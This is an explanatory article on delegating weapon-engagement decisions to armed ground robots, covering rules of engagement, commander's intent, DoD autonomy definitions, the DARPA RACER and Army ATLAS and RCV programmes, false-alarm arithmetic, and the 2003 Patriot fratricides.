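# Delegating engagement decisions to autonomous ground combat systems

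## Rules of engagement, commander's intent and the steps of an attack

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no one aboard, whether a person steers it by radio or it drives itself. Several armies have armed such vehicles. An armed UGV has to cross difficult ground and use its weapon only where orders and the law allow. Crossing ground is mostly a matter of mechanics and pattern recognition. Using a weapon calls for judgement about the law and the mission, some of which a commander might delegate to the machine within stated limits.

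An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the choice of the target to the shot. Soldiers making engagement decisions follow two kinds of instruction. Their rules of engagement limit the force they may use, and their commander's intent sets the purpose that force must serve. Both kinds of instruction are much older than armed robots, and officers wrote them for other people to read.

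### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that set out when, where, against whom and with what a force may use its weapons. They must always comply with the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) stresses, so they can be stricter than the law but not more permissive. Governments often narrow them for political reasons. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence opinion abroad or to keep a conflict from escalating, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference manual for US military lawyers. In Afghanistan in 2009, General Stanley McChrystal tightened the standards for air strikes to protect civilians. Later US military analysis found that this helped to reduce civilian casualties from air power, according to *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and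 What ROE Actually Do* (2026). At a briefing in March 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, promised to fight without "stupid rules of engagement", but a government can loosen its ROE only within the limits of the law.

The United States layers its rules on top of the Standing Rules of Engagement of June 2005, a partly secret text that the Department of Defense (2023) released with deletions. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Some weapons and tactics need permission from the Secretary or a commander directly below the Secretary. Otherwise, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted. Commanders at every level may add restrictions for their own mission if they report them upward. The *Operational Law Handbook* gives an example in which a regional commander leaves unobserved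 indirect fire (shelling that no one watches land) unrestricted, but a subordinate task-force commander wants it restricted, so the troops receive the stricter rule. The rules may change often in the first days of an operation.

Under the standing rules, a soldier may fire either in self-defence or under mission authority. Self-defence is a response to a hostile act, such as an attack on US forces, or to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. (Imminent need not mean immediate.) A unit's commander always keeps the right and the duty to defend the unit, but may limit how individual members defend themselves. Mission authority is permission to use force to accomplish the assigned mission, and superiors may restrict it as they see fit. Once the proper authority declares an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for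 them to do anything threatening. Soldiers often confuse the two grounds for firing. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes the confusion partly to loose definitions in the standing rules.

Mission authority usually also requires positive identification. In US practice, this commonly means reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target, which takes more than seeing a shape in a gunsight but less than proof.

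Ordinary soldiers rarely see the full rules. They get a pocket card, for which the handbook recommends short sentences, plain words, one idea at a time and an "as of" date, so that nobody works from last week's version. An invented card for a company guarding a bridge might read:

> Rules for the bridge guard, as of 4 May
>
> 1. Treat the Northern Brigade as hostile. You may attack its soldiers and vehicles once you have positively identified them.
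> 2. Do not attack anyone who surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight.
> 3. Fire at other people only if they commit a hostile act or show hostile intent.
> 4. Do not fire within 200 metres of the clinic without the company commander's permission.
> 5. You may use deadly force to protect the pumping station.
> 6. Detain anyone who tampers with the bridge and hand them to the military police.
> 7. You may always defend yourself and your unit.

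These lines differ greatly in how much judgement they require. A soldier can use a map and a rangefinder to determine whether a target lies within 200 metres of the clinic, but has to infer hostile intent from the way a car approaches or a man holds a bag. The Department of Defense text gives examples for operations at sea and in the air but warns that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent".

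Soldiers at checkpoints therefore try to infer a driver's intent from the response to signs, barriers and loudspeakers, and may go on to use laser dazzlers and warning shots. The army calls this escalation of force. It works best at a fixed post. According to the handbook, convoys and foot patrols find it much harder because they cannot set up the site beforehand. A moving robot has the same difficulty.

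### Three legal rules for an attack

Beneath the orders lies the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules govern almost every attack.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. In the standing ROE, the word also has another meaning: it limits self-defence to the force needed for a decisive response. The text expressly warns against confusing this with limiting collateral damage.

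The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means that spare civilians. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target proves to be protected or the harm to civilians excessive. Participants in the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, among others, disagree about how long before the shot a person can make these judgements.

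### Command, control and intent

Nothing so far gives a soldier a reason to fire. The reason comes down through command.

Armies usually speak of command and control together. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) uses the Pentagon's single definition for both, which is a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. Australian doctrine, as set out in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), separates the two. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and to lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, and it concerns how orders are carried out. For example, an officer exercises command by sending a platoon to hold a bridge, and control by directing the platoon's machine-gunner onto a target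 over the radio.

Mission command leans heavily towards the first. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to decide how. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had forces spread over more ground than one general could oversee. He preferred general directives to detailed orders and encouraged his officers to think for themselves. The practice is called *Auftragstaktik* in German, roughly "mission tactics". It is now NATO's stated command philosophy, though members differ in how far they follow it. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that modern networks encourage the opposite. A general who can watch every squad on a screen may stop guiding subordinates and start directing each squad's movements.

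The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, makes this latitude workable by guiding subordinates when the plan no longer fits. In Australian doctrine, the intent also outlines the method, and mission command is impossible without a stated intent. The doctrine also requires trust based on competence at the particular task, so a commander might reasonably give the same subordinate wide latitude in one task and little in another.

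For the company at the bridge, the intent might be "Keep the bridge whole and open until Thursday, so that the townspeople can leave and the division can cross." This doesn't mention weapons, and the ROE card deliberately leaves out the Thursday deadline. The *Operational Law Handbook* advises drafters to keep strategy and tactics out of ROE because a commander should convey them through the battle order and in person. Anyone deciding whether to fire has to combine the intent with the rules on the card.

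### One engagement, step by step

Suppose the company has a tracked robot with a thermal camera and a small cannon, and sends it to a rise on the far bank to watch the road. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the "kill chain" as three steps: identify, track and engage. A finer division helps here because the kind of question to be answered changes during the sequence.

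The robot first has to move. Whether it can depends mostly on physical conditions, such as whether its tracks will grip the slope and the soil will bear its weight. It also has to perceive the terrain correctly, since tall grass may hide a ditch. A misjudgment leaves the robot stuck or on its side, which is expensive, but this step involves no use of force.

Next, the system has to detect whether anything is there. Its camera might pick up a warm patch behind a hedge. Someone has set the threshold at which a patch counts as a detection, and that threshold is a compromise. If it is too low, the operator gets alarms for sheep and sun-warmed stones, and if it is too high, the system misses a camouflaged gun crew.

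Classifying means working out what the patch is. Target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "person", generally with a confidence score. Suppose it now returns "armoured vehicle" and, just beside it, "person". This is still a question of perception, with a right answer that a closer look would confirm.

Legal questions first arise at the identification step, which includes positive identification. This step establishes whose vehicle it is, or who a person is. Both sides may drive the same model of vehicle. A person may be a soldier of the Northern Brigade, a policeman, a farmer with a shotgun, or a soldier who has just put his hands up, and the same label can be correct for all four. Markings and behaviour help, but the deciding fact often comes from outside the camera's view, in a report that a friendly patrol is overdue or that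 refugees are coming down the road.

Someone must then decide whether they may fire and whether they should. The first question is legal and depends on the card, the distance to the clinic, the civilians nearby, and proportionality. The second is whether firing serves the commander's purpose. Suppose the vehicle does belong to the Northern Brigade, no civilian is close, and it has driven onto the bridge. The card and the law both permit the shot. But a burning wreck would block the crossing, which the commander wants open until Thursday, so a gunner who understood the intent might well wait until the vehicle had crossed.

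Firing is once more a physical matter, which depends on range, wind, the steadiness of the mount and what lies behind the target. But judgments made in earlier steps can become outdated. If a bus pulls up beside the target in the seconds before the shot, the duty of precaution requires whoever controls the weapon to stop the attack.

The last step is assessment. Sensors can show whether the vehicle still works, but sensors alone cannot settle whether to shoot again. Crew members who crawl out wounded and unable to fight have gained legal protection since the first round, so a second round needs its own identification and its own decision. That decision also depends on the purpose of the attack, including whether the crossing is now safe, and on whether the commander needs to know what happened before anyone acts further.

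### Three categories of weapon

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in 2023, classifies weapons by who selects the target. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement. Academic writers often use "human in the loop" for roughly the semi-autonomous category and "human on the loop" for the operator-supervised one.

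Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the targets, not on who drives. A robot that crosses ten kilometres of forest on its own and then waits for an operator to pick the target is semi-autonomous, while a vehicle steered entirely by a person would count as an autonomous weapon if its turret chose its own targets.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still do a good deal on its own after the operator selects a target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition, could chase a selected target after the data link failed. The boundary is harder to draw when the operator selects a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, which is one of the directive's examples. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive,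 the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

The hardware also does not determine whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, Anduril's customers would be using the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, even though the drones are capable of more autonomy. A change of settings and orders might take them out of that category.

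### Why land is harder than air

Detection and classification are less reliable on the ground than in the air, even before any legal question comes up. An aircraft usually stands out against an empty sky, but hedges, fences, smoke and the corners of buildings often hide part of an object from a ground sensor at the height of a car roof. Stoves, livestock and parked lorries also give off heat, just as soldiers and tanks do.

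The legal questions also come up more often. People live along the roads that armies use, and only a house wall may separate a gun position from a family. A target recognition error that would waste a missile in open desert can kill civilians in a village street. Even if the target is identified correctly, the attack may still be disproportionate.

The third problem is radio communication. Hills, trees and buildings block signals to and from a low antenna, and an enemy will try to jam whatever gets through. Hepworth and colleagues list narrow bandwidth, delay and intermittent signals among the problems that robots meet in military service. A ground robot in a gully cannot climb to recover its connection, as a drone sometimes can. Engineers use the term "lost link" when a vehicle can no longer exchange messages with its operator. During lost link, a semi-autonomous robot is limited to the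 targets its operator selected earlier, and an operator-supervised robot runs unsupervised.

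## The US Army's robotic combat vehicles

In 2019 the US Army planned a family of armed robots that would scout ahead of its crewed armoured vehicles and guard their flanks. The robots would take on jobs such as reconnaissance over large areas, while soldiers would keep what the Army computer scientist Rob Beckinger called the "complex cognitive decisions" (Lafontaine, *Army Futures Leveraging Mission Command for Effective Soldier, Robot Teams*, 2019).

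DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, paid for software that could drive off-road. Army laboratories developed software that could find targets and aim a gun. The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) programme had to combine driving, shooting and radio control in a machine that soldiers could use in combat.

### Driving off-road

Off-road driving software has to work out which ground the vehicle can cross, whereas a self-driving car can mostly assume that the road will hold it. *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of the teams in DARPA's programme, did this with software named X-Racer. The laboratory ran it on a converted Polaris buggy with four cameras and three lidars (laser scanners that measure distance).

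The software builds its map from readings taken at many positions, so it must first estimate how the vehicle has moved. It does this by combining laser scans with inertial measurements, so it can work without GPS. A neural network labels each pixel of the camera images with a class such as trail, vegetation, rock or sky. X-Racer discards laser returns from dust and from the buggy's own body, then matches each remaining point to the camera label at the same spot.

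X-Racer collects these labelled points in a three-dimensional grid of 20-centimetre cubes. The grid covers an area of 100 by 100 metres around the vehicle and is 30 metres high. The software uses it to estimate the surface of the ground, which is difficult because a laser often hits the top of the grass instead of the soil. It starts from the lowest occupied cube in each column and applies hand-written rules. One rule lets it ignore anything labelled "tree" more than 2.5 metres up, so that the vehicle can drive under branches.

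The software then scores the risk of each patch of ground. It combines slope, roughness, bumps and drops with the risks from hard and soft obstacles, and assigns more uncertainty where the laser has returned few points. The result is a range of possible risks to a wheel. X-Racer reduces this range to one number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe) using conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

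That share can affect the vehicle's route. Suppose a patch of tall grass has a one in ten chance of hiding a ditch, giving it an average risk of 0.1. If the engineers count only the worst tenth of outcomes, the patch scores 1 and the vehicle goes around it. If they count the worst half, the patch scores 0.2 and the vehicle may well drive through. So even for driving, a person has decided how much danger is acceptable.

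A planner turns the cost map into a path and commands for the vehicle. It tries many slightly different sequences of steering and throttle in a model of the vehicle and scores the resulting paths on time to the goal, risk and smoothness. It then blends the sequences, giving the best-scoring ones the most weight. The planner must also respect strict limits on rollover, collision and speed. It looks five seconds ahead and repeats the calculation 30 times a second.

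Delay limits how fast the vehicle can safely go. X-Racer needed more than half a second to get from sensing the ground to a finished cost map. If, for illustration, the brakes take 5 metres per second off the speed every second, a buggy travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 10 metres before the map is ready and another 40 before it stops. That total of 50 metres is as far ahead as the map extends. Frey and colleagues built RoadRunner, a neural network that predicts height and risk directly from the sensor data, partly to shorten this delay. It takes about 140 milliseconds, which would cut the total to 43 metres.

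Distant goals also cause trouble. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reports that when researchers gave X-Racer a goal 100 metres away, it plotted a path straight through obstacles it had not yet detected. A later, longer-range version of the network planned a path around them.

Frey and colleagues also measured how many hazards RoadRunner found. On the drives that supplied its training data, it flagged 90% of the hazardous cells in the map, and 78% of its flags were right. At a different site in the same ecological region, it flagged only 30%, and 41% of its flags were right. The change of site explains only a small part of this drop, because the network flagged just 36% on unseen stretches of the training drives. The percentages also cover the whole map, including distant and hidden ground. A vehicle sees a rock several times before reaching it, so it can drive better than one would expect from these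 percentages.

### RACER's field results

DARPA began its Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme in 2021. University and NASA teams put their own software on identical vehicles and took them to military training grounds about every six months. DARPA reported the following results in a 2022 announcement, *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023), and *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

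| Experiment | Place | Autonomous runs | Length of each run | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | over 40 | about 3 km | just under 32 km/h |
| March 2023 | Fort Irwin, California | over 55 | about 6–18 km | about 40 km/h |
| Late 2023 | Training areas in Texas | over 30 | about 5–16 km | up to 48 km/h |

Average speeds were much lower. In March 2023, when the vehicles first ran with nobody aboard and a safety operator followed in another car, the teams covered 396 km in 24.6 hours, an average of 16 km/h. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, wanted the robots to go at least as fast as an M1 Abrams tank, whose average speed he put at about 28 km/h in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*.

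The Texas runs were a harder test of adaptability because the teams had never worked in the area, had no sensor data from it and got no practice before the official courses. Their vehicles did as well at night as during the day. DARPA also brought in a 12-ton tracked vehicle, about the size of a future robotic combat vehicle, though at that stage it only followed set routes.

The number of human interventions may matter more than speed to a soldier who has other tasks. The first-phase goal allowed one intervention every 2 km. After the March 2023 experiment, Young said that the teams had reduced interventions, but DARPA gave no count then or in its account of the Texas testing.

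Any count of operator interventions depends on what researchers include. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) defines an intervention as an operator stepping in when the robot is about to drive onto lethal terrain or commits to a route it could complete only by doubling back. Doubling back would not damage the vehicle, but it could delay an attack.

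University-style tests from 2026 do include counts, mostly for small or slow vehicles. In *FLINT* (2026), the best of three terrain-reading programs reached an autonomy rate of 99.0%. Another managed the longest stretch without help, 810 metres in about 22 minutes, which is slower than walking pace. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a robot built on a hobby truck covered about 2 km of brush and tall grass across all its trials. The runs without help from an overhead drone needed ten manual interventions. A heavy tracked vehicle could flatten some of the bushes that stop a model truck, so these rates can't be applied directly to an armoured robot. Small vehicles can also be fast. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself off-road at 6–10 metres per second.

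RACER was ending when DARPA published *RACER's finish line* (2026) in January. In October 2025, Army engineers had paired the heavy vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The next month, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Young said that retraining the software for new terrain now took a day, when it would once have taken weeks. DARPA reports that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in these final trials, but it gives no distances or speeds.

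### ATLAS and the aimed gun

RACER did not cover the search for enemies. Young called driving the "base skill" and told AFCEA that detecting enemy forces would typically need different sensors and algorithms. The Army was developing these separately in a project called ATLAS, intended for crewed tanks and other ground combat vehicles.

Tank gunnery is slow because the crew must turn the turret to search for targets, choose the ammunition, measure the range with a laser, and repeat these steps for each target. In October 2020 the Army showed reporters a prototype that automated much of this work. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes how it worked.

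An infrared sensor on top of the turret rotates constantly and feeds its images to a machine-learning program, which picks out possible threats. Images of these appear in a column on the left of a touchscreen. When the gunner touches one, the turret turns until the gun points at the centre of the object. The software also recommends ammunition and a setting, such as a single shot or a burst. The gunner can accept the recommendation and pull the trigger, change the settings first, or break off the engagement. The process can take a few seconds.

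Since the gunner selects each target, ATLAS as demonstrated would count as a semi-autonomous weapon. Dawne Deaver, who led the project at one of the Army's laboratories, said that soldiers would always make the final decision about whether a target was a threat. The software's own judgment is therefore provisional. Judging whether a target is a threat involves both classification and identification, and the software often lacks the information to settle the question.

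SOFREP's *The Army’s ATLAS program isn’t building killer robots (yet)* lists prioritising threats among the tasks in which ATLAS would help soldiers. C4ISRNET does not explain how the software ordered its column of pictures. It might put the nearest object first, or the most dangerous, or the newest, and each rule could lead a hurried gunner to a different first shot.

The project had caused controversy in 2019. Early that year, the Army asked companies and academics for ideas on "autonomous target acquisition technology". The notice, quoted by Army Technology, said that vehicles should be able to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least three times faster" than crews could manually. Quartz reported this under a headline about AI-powered killing machines.

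The Army responded by adding a paragraph to the notice. The paragraph, printed in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, placed all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions under the Pentagon's existing directive on such weapons. In it, the Army denied that the notice represented "a change in DoD policy towards autonomy in weapon systems" and promised to check every use of machine learning against the department's legal and ethical standards. Gizmodo noted that the Army left the original wording unchanged, including the demand for speed. According to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), the Office of the Secretary of Defense suggested amending the notice.

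By October 2020 the name had also changed. The second A in ATLAS had stood for "Automated", but in Thompson's *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (2020), an Army video, it stood for "Aided".

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Army Technology that a person who can only veto the machine's choice does not have meaningful control. He wanted people to deliberate over the legitimacy of the targets before every attack. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at a Washington think tank, compared ATLAS to the blind-spot monitor in a car and thought it would make gunners less likely to miss an intended target. The 2020 prototype gives the gunner more than a veto, because nothing happens until the gunner touches a picture. But it does not guarantee the deliberation Sharkey wanted, and the project was meant to shorten the time available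 for it.

### The soldier experiments

While the laboratories worked on tank turrets, the RCV programme tested armed robots with ordinary soldiers. It had no purpose-built robots yet, so engineers converted four M113s, old tracked personnel carriers, and gave each a 7.62 mm machine gun. Two modified Bradley fighting vehicles served as control stations. *Soldiers to operate armed robotic vehicles from upgraded Bradleys* (Kimmons, 2019) describes a plan for each Bradley to carry a driver, a gunner and four soldiers in the rear, who would operate two of the robots. Each uncrewed robot would therefore need two operators, or three soldiers counting the Bradley's driver and gunner.

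Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tested this platoon in manoeuvres and live firing at Fort Carson, Colorado, in summer 2020. Lacdan (2020), in *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, reports that the soldiers could control the robots from up to 2,000 metres away, but struggled to reach that distance in dense forest. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who oversaw the work, had told Fox News before the trials that he expected trouble with the network.

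The robots also lacked abilities that drivers take for granted. Sergeant Matthew Morris complained that he could not see downwards at the edge of a steep slope, where the vehicle might overturn. Coffman said that a driver who feels soft sand under the wheels shifts to a lower gear, and that the robots needed the same sensitivity. Major Corey Wallace told Army Times, in *Army's 4th ID runs robot wingmen on scouting maneuvers* (2020), that a robot could not tell whether a puddle was two inches deep or a "Marianas Trench".

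After an earlier demonstration in Washington State, soldiers said they felt comfortable with the controls within two days, according to Kimmons. Using the robots in a mock battle was more tiring. Sergeant Scott Conklin told Lacdan that a two-person crew could handle the extra workload, but that the frenetic pace of working with all-round cameras made the robots challenging to operate.

People decided when the robots fired. In the earlier trial that Fox News describes, the robots scouted, called for artillery and attacked targets only when soldiers directed them to. Coffman said, "We don't want the machine deciding," and wanted specific rules for what the machine would and would not do.

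The targeting software at Fort Carson could not have taken over in any case. Roque (2020) reports for the defence publisher Janes that, according to Coffman, the software worked while the vehicle stood still, but the Army had yet to work out how to use it on the move and pass the result to the gunner. The weapon mount also needed work before it could stay steady across rough ground. Coffman was delighted with a map that showed soldiers where their robots were.

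The Army worked on some of these problems over the next two years. The U.S. Army's *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (2021) describes tests in New Jersey in spring 2021 of ways to improve the radios. That June, crews at Fort Dix used a control station that let them steer a robot remotely or give it waypoints, according to the U.S. Army's *DEVCOM Engineers test RCV-M at Fort Dix*. A soldier who sets waypoints still chooses the points on the map but delegates the driving between them.

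A larger trial followed at Fort Hood, Texas, in summer 2022. Inside Defense reports a plan for 18 vehicles and a company of soldiers. Aliotta (2022) writes in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* that the trial was meant to inform decisions about what to buy. Colonel Scott Shaw says in the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* that the service still had two soldiers to one robot in some cases and was working towards one soldier to many robots.

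One soldier cannot steer many robots by hand, let alone study every picture they send back. The Army's staffing goal therefore depends on delegating more of the driving, and it also creates pressure to delegate more of the targeting.

### Cuts and a cheaper replacement

The Army first planned robots in three sizes. The light version, weighing up to 10 tons, would be expendable, and the heavy version, weighing up to 30 tons, would be able to destroy any known enemy armoured vehicle. By 2023 the Army was concentrating on the light version, and in 2024 it settled on a single common chassis.

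The driving software fell short, and the January 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* collected complaints about it. After the Army assessed off-road software in June 2024, one official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". Another called the technology "not that great" because soldiers had to step in so often. Much of the criticism concerned the Robotic Technology Kernel, a driving package developed by the Army. Even optimistic leaders conceded that soldiers could use the early robots only for a limited range of missions.

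These verdicts came after RACER's fast runs in Texas but are compatible with them. DARPA had reported the speed and length of the runs its teams completed. The Army officials were judging software that an ordinary unit would have to use regularly, and they cared how often a soldier had to take over.

In March 2025 the Army chose Textron's Ripsaw M3 as its Robotic Combat Vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025). Within about two months it decided to halt the program. The Congressional Research Service reported in May that the Army still wanted robotic combat vehicles but did not want to tie itself to one vendor and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the cancellation unfair and "a real mistake", Defense Daily reports in *Collins Slams Army’s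 Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*.

The replacement, called the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, had appeared by August 2025. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* gives a price cap of $650,000 per vehicle, a little over a fifth of the old figure. The lower price makes the loss of a vehicle easier to accept, but it also leaves less money for the sensors that driving and target recognition depend on.

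Interest in ground robots was high again by late 2026. Uncrewed systems dominated the displays at the Army's big October conference in Washington, according to Defense News' *Recap* (2026). Ceder's *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026) describes one exhibit, Hypercraft's new Razorback vehicle, which uses Forterra's self-driving software. The Army was also setting up new formations to test autonomous warfare. In Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026), the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, pointed to the small robots that deliver goods in cities and said that "surely your Army can figure this out".

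The Army next plans to test supply-hauling robots in Arctic conditions at Camp Ripley in Minnesota, Peck (2026) reports in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*. Hauling supplies makes sense as an early job for a self-driving vehicle, since nobody has to decide whether to shoot.

### False alarms

There is much less public evidence on target recognition than on driving. Coffman called the robots' ability to spot enemies at Fort Carson "exceptional", and the Army claims in its ATLAS video that a crew can engage three targets in the time it now takes to engage one. Neither statement gives an error rate, and the accounts by Roque, Lacdan and C4ISRNET contain no detection or false-alarm figures. They therefore don't show how well the software performs with clutter, camouflage or unfamiliar terrain.

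Driving software gives a rough idea of what to expect from target detectors. RoadRunner found far fewer hazards outside its training data than within it. In *FLINT*, the program that learned from human-labelled images scored best on a standard set of recorded scenes but did worse than both rivals in live driving. Even familiar objects can cause errors. Frey and colleagues note that lidar misses metal wire fences and that image software easily misclassifies them. Target detectors face a further difficulty because soldiers deliberately hide vehicles, draping nets over them and parking them under trees to conceal the outline and patch of heat that a detector looks for.

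Even a good detector produces many false alarms when real targets are rare. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual system. Suppose a robot's sensor passes over 1,000 objects in a day, 20 of which are hostile vehicles. The software detects 95% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

- It flags 19 of the 20 hostile vehicles (95% of 20) and misses one.
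- It flags 49 of the 980 other objects (5% of 980).
- The gunner therefore sees 68 alerts, of which 19 are right. That is 28%.

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

> share of alerts that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, which varies with the place, not the software. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, as they might be in a tank battle, the same detector would be right in 83% of its alerts. A company that tests its product on a range full of targets can therefore honestly report a figure that would be much lower on a country road. For 95% of its alerts to be right with only 20 hostile vehicles, the detector could flag only one of the 980 harmless objects, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

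The effect of the 49 false alerts depends on the gunner at the screen. If the gunner spends five seconds on each of the 68 pictures, checking them takes nearly six minutes, spread over the day. A gunner who recognises nine out of ten mistakes would still let about five through. One who has come to trust the machine, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003, may let through many more. Nobody checks the vehicle the machine missed, because its picture never appears on the screen.

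### Where driving and shooting meet

Engineers can build the driving and targeting software separately, and the two programs can have different makers, tests and budgets. Army officials stressed that ATLAS would work on any chassis or turret, and DARPA designed the RACER software for any vehicle with suitable sensors. Coffman's rule that humans stay in charge of the weapon still applies if software does all the driving.

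In use, driving and shooting affect each other. X-Racer's cost map scores terrain by its danger to the vehicle and does not account for civilians nearby. In the invented example of the company at the bridge, the robot might have two routes to the rise on the far bank, one across a bumpy field and one along a smooth lane behind some houses. The planner would choose the lane because it is smoother. If the robot met the enemy there, its gun could fire only along the village street, and anyone firing back would be firing towards the houses. The choice of route would have determined which targets the gunner sees, and who lives next to them, before anyone made an engagement decision.

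Young wanted later RACER software to keep vehicles from being silhouetted on hill crests, and DARPA's staff asked soldiers in Texas how they would reason about such things. A robot that keeps to low ground is harder to hit but more likely to lose its radio link. A commander should decide how much supervision to give up for concealment, even though the software treats the decision as a choice between two paths.

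A commander can take back some of this control before the robot sets off. The planner already rejects paths that would roll the vehicle over, and engineers could make it reject the lane behind the houses or any route out of radio contact. But somebody has to foresee the problem and mark it on the map. Young told AFCEA that even the best maps available to his programme lacked the detail it needed.

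The list of targets shapes what the gunner decides. By the time the gunner considers whether to fire, the software has chosen which objects to show and in what order, pointed the gun at the middle of the selected one and proposed the ammunition. The gunner can reject all of it, but that takes more effort than pulling the trigger. An unaided crew's view is also selective, because its members look where they expect trouble and miss what lies behind them. A sensor that keeps turning could show them a civilian bus as well as a tank, if its designers made it display buses.

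The Army could measure how strongly the list influences gunners by showing them the same scene with the pictures in different orders, or with a few wrong pictures included, and comparing whom they choose to shoot. Forty soldiers had tried ATLAS by October 2020, mostly in virtual reality. C4ISRNET's account of those sessions describes feedback on the system but mentions no such comparison.

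## The Patriot missile system in 2003

The US Army had delegated identifying targets to software long before it tried ATLAS. Its Patriot air-defence system, in service since 1984, can detect and classify objects in the sky and shoot at them with little help from its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

Unlike a combat vehicle, a Patriot battery consists of a parked radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control cabin where soldiers sit at screens. Its targets are in the air and move much faster than anything on a road. But an armed ground robot would, like the Patriot, depend on software that assigns objects to classes, orders that permit fire at some of those classes, and a person who has to catch mistakes in limited time over an unreliable radio link. A robot has the advantage that its operator may sit two kilometres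 away, so a commander can order it to hold fire and accept its loss, whereas the Patriot crews thought a missile was coming at them.

### From track to target

A track is an object that the radar follows over time. Patriot's computer classifies each track by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The most important classes in 2003 were tactical ballistic missiles, which Iraq might have armed with chemicals, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself.

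The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends each object a radio challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but a silent aircraft may be friendly too, because its transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the code. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. If transponders had failed on one flight in a thousand, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 41 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with nine missiles.

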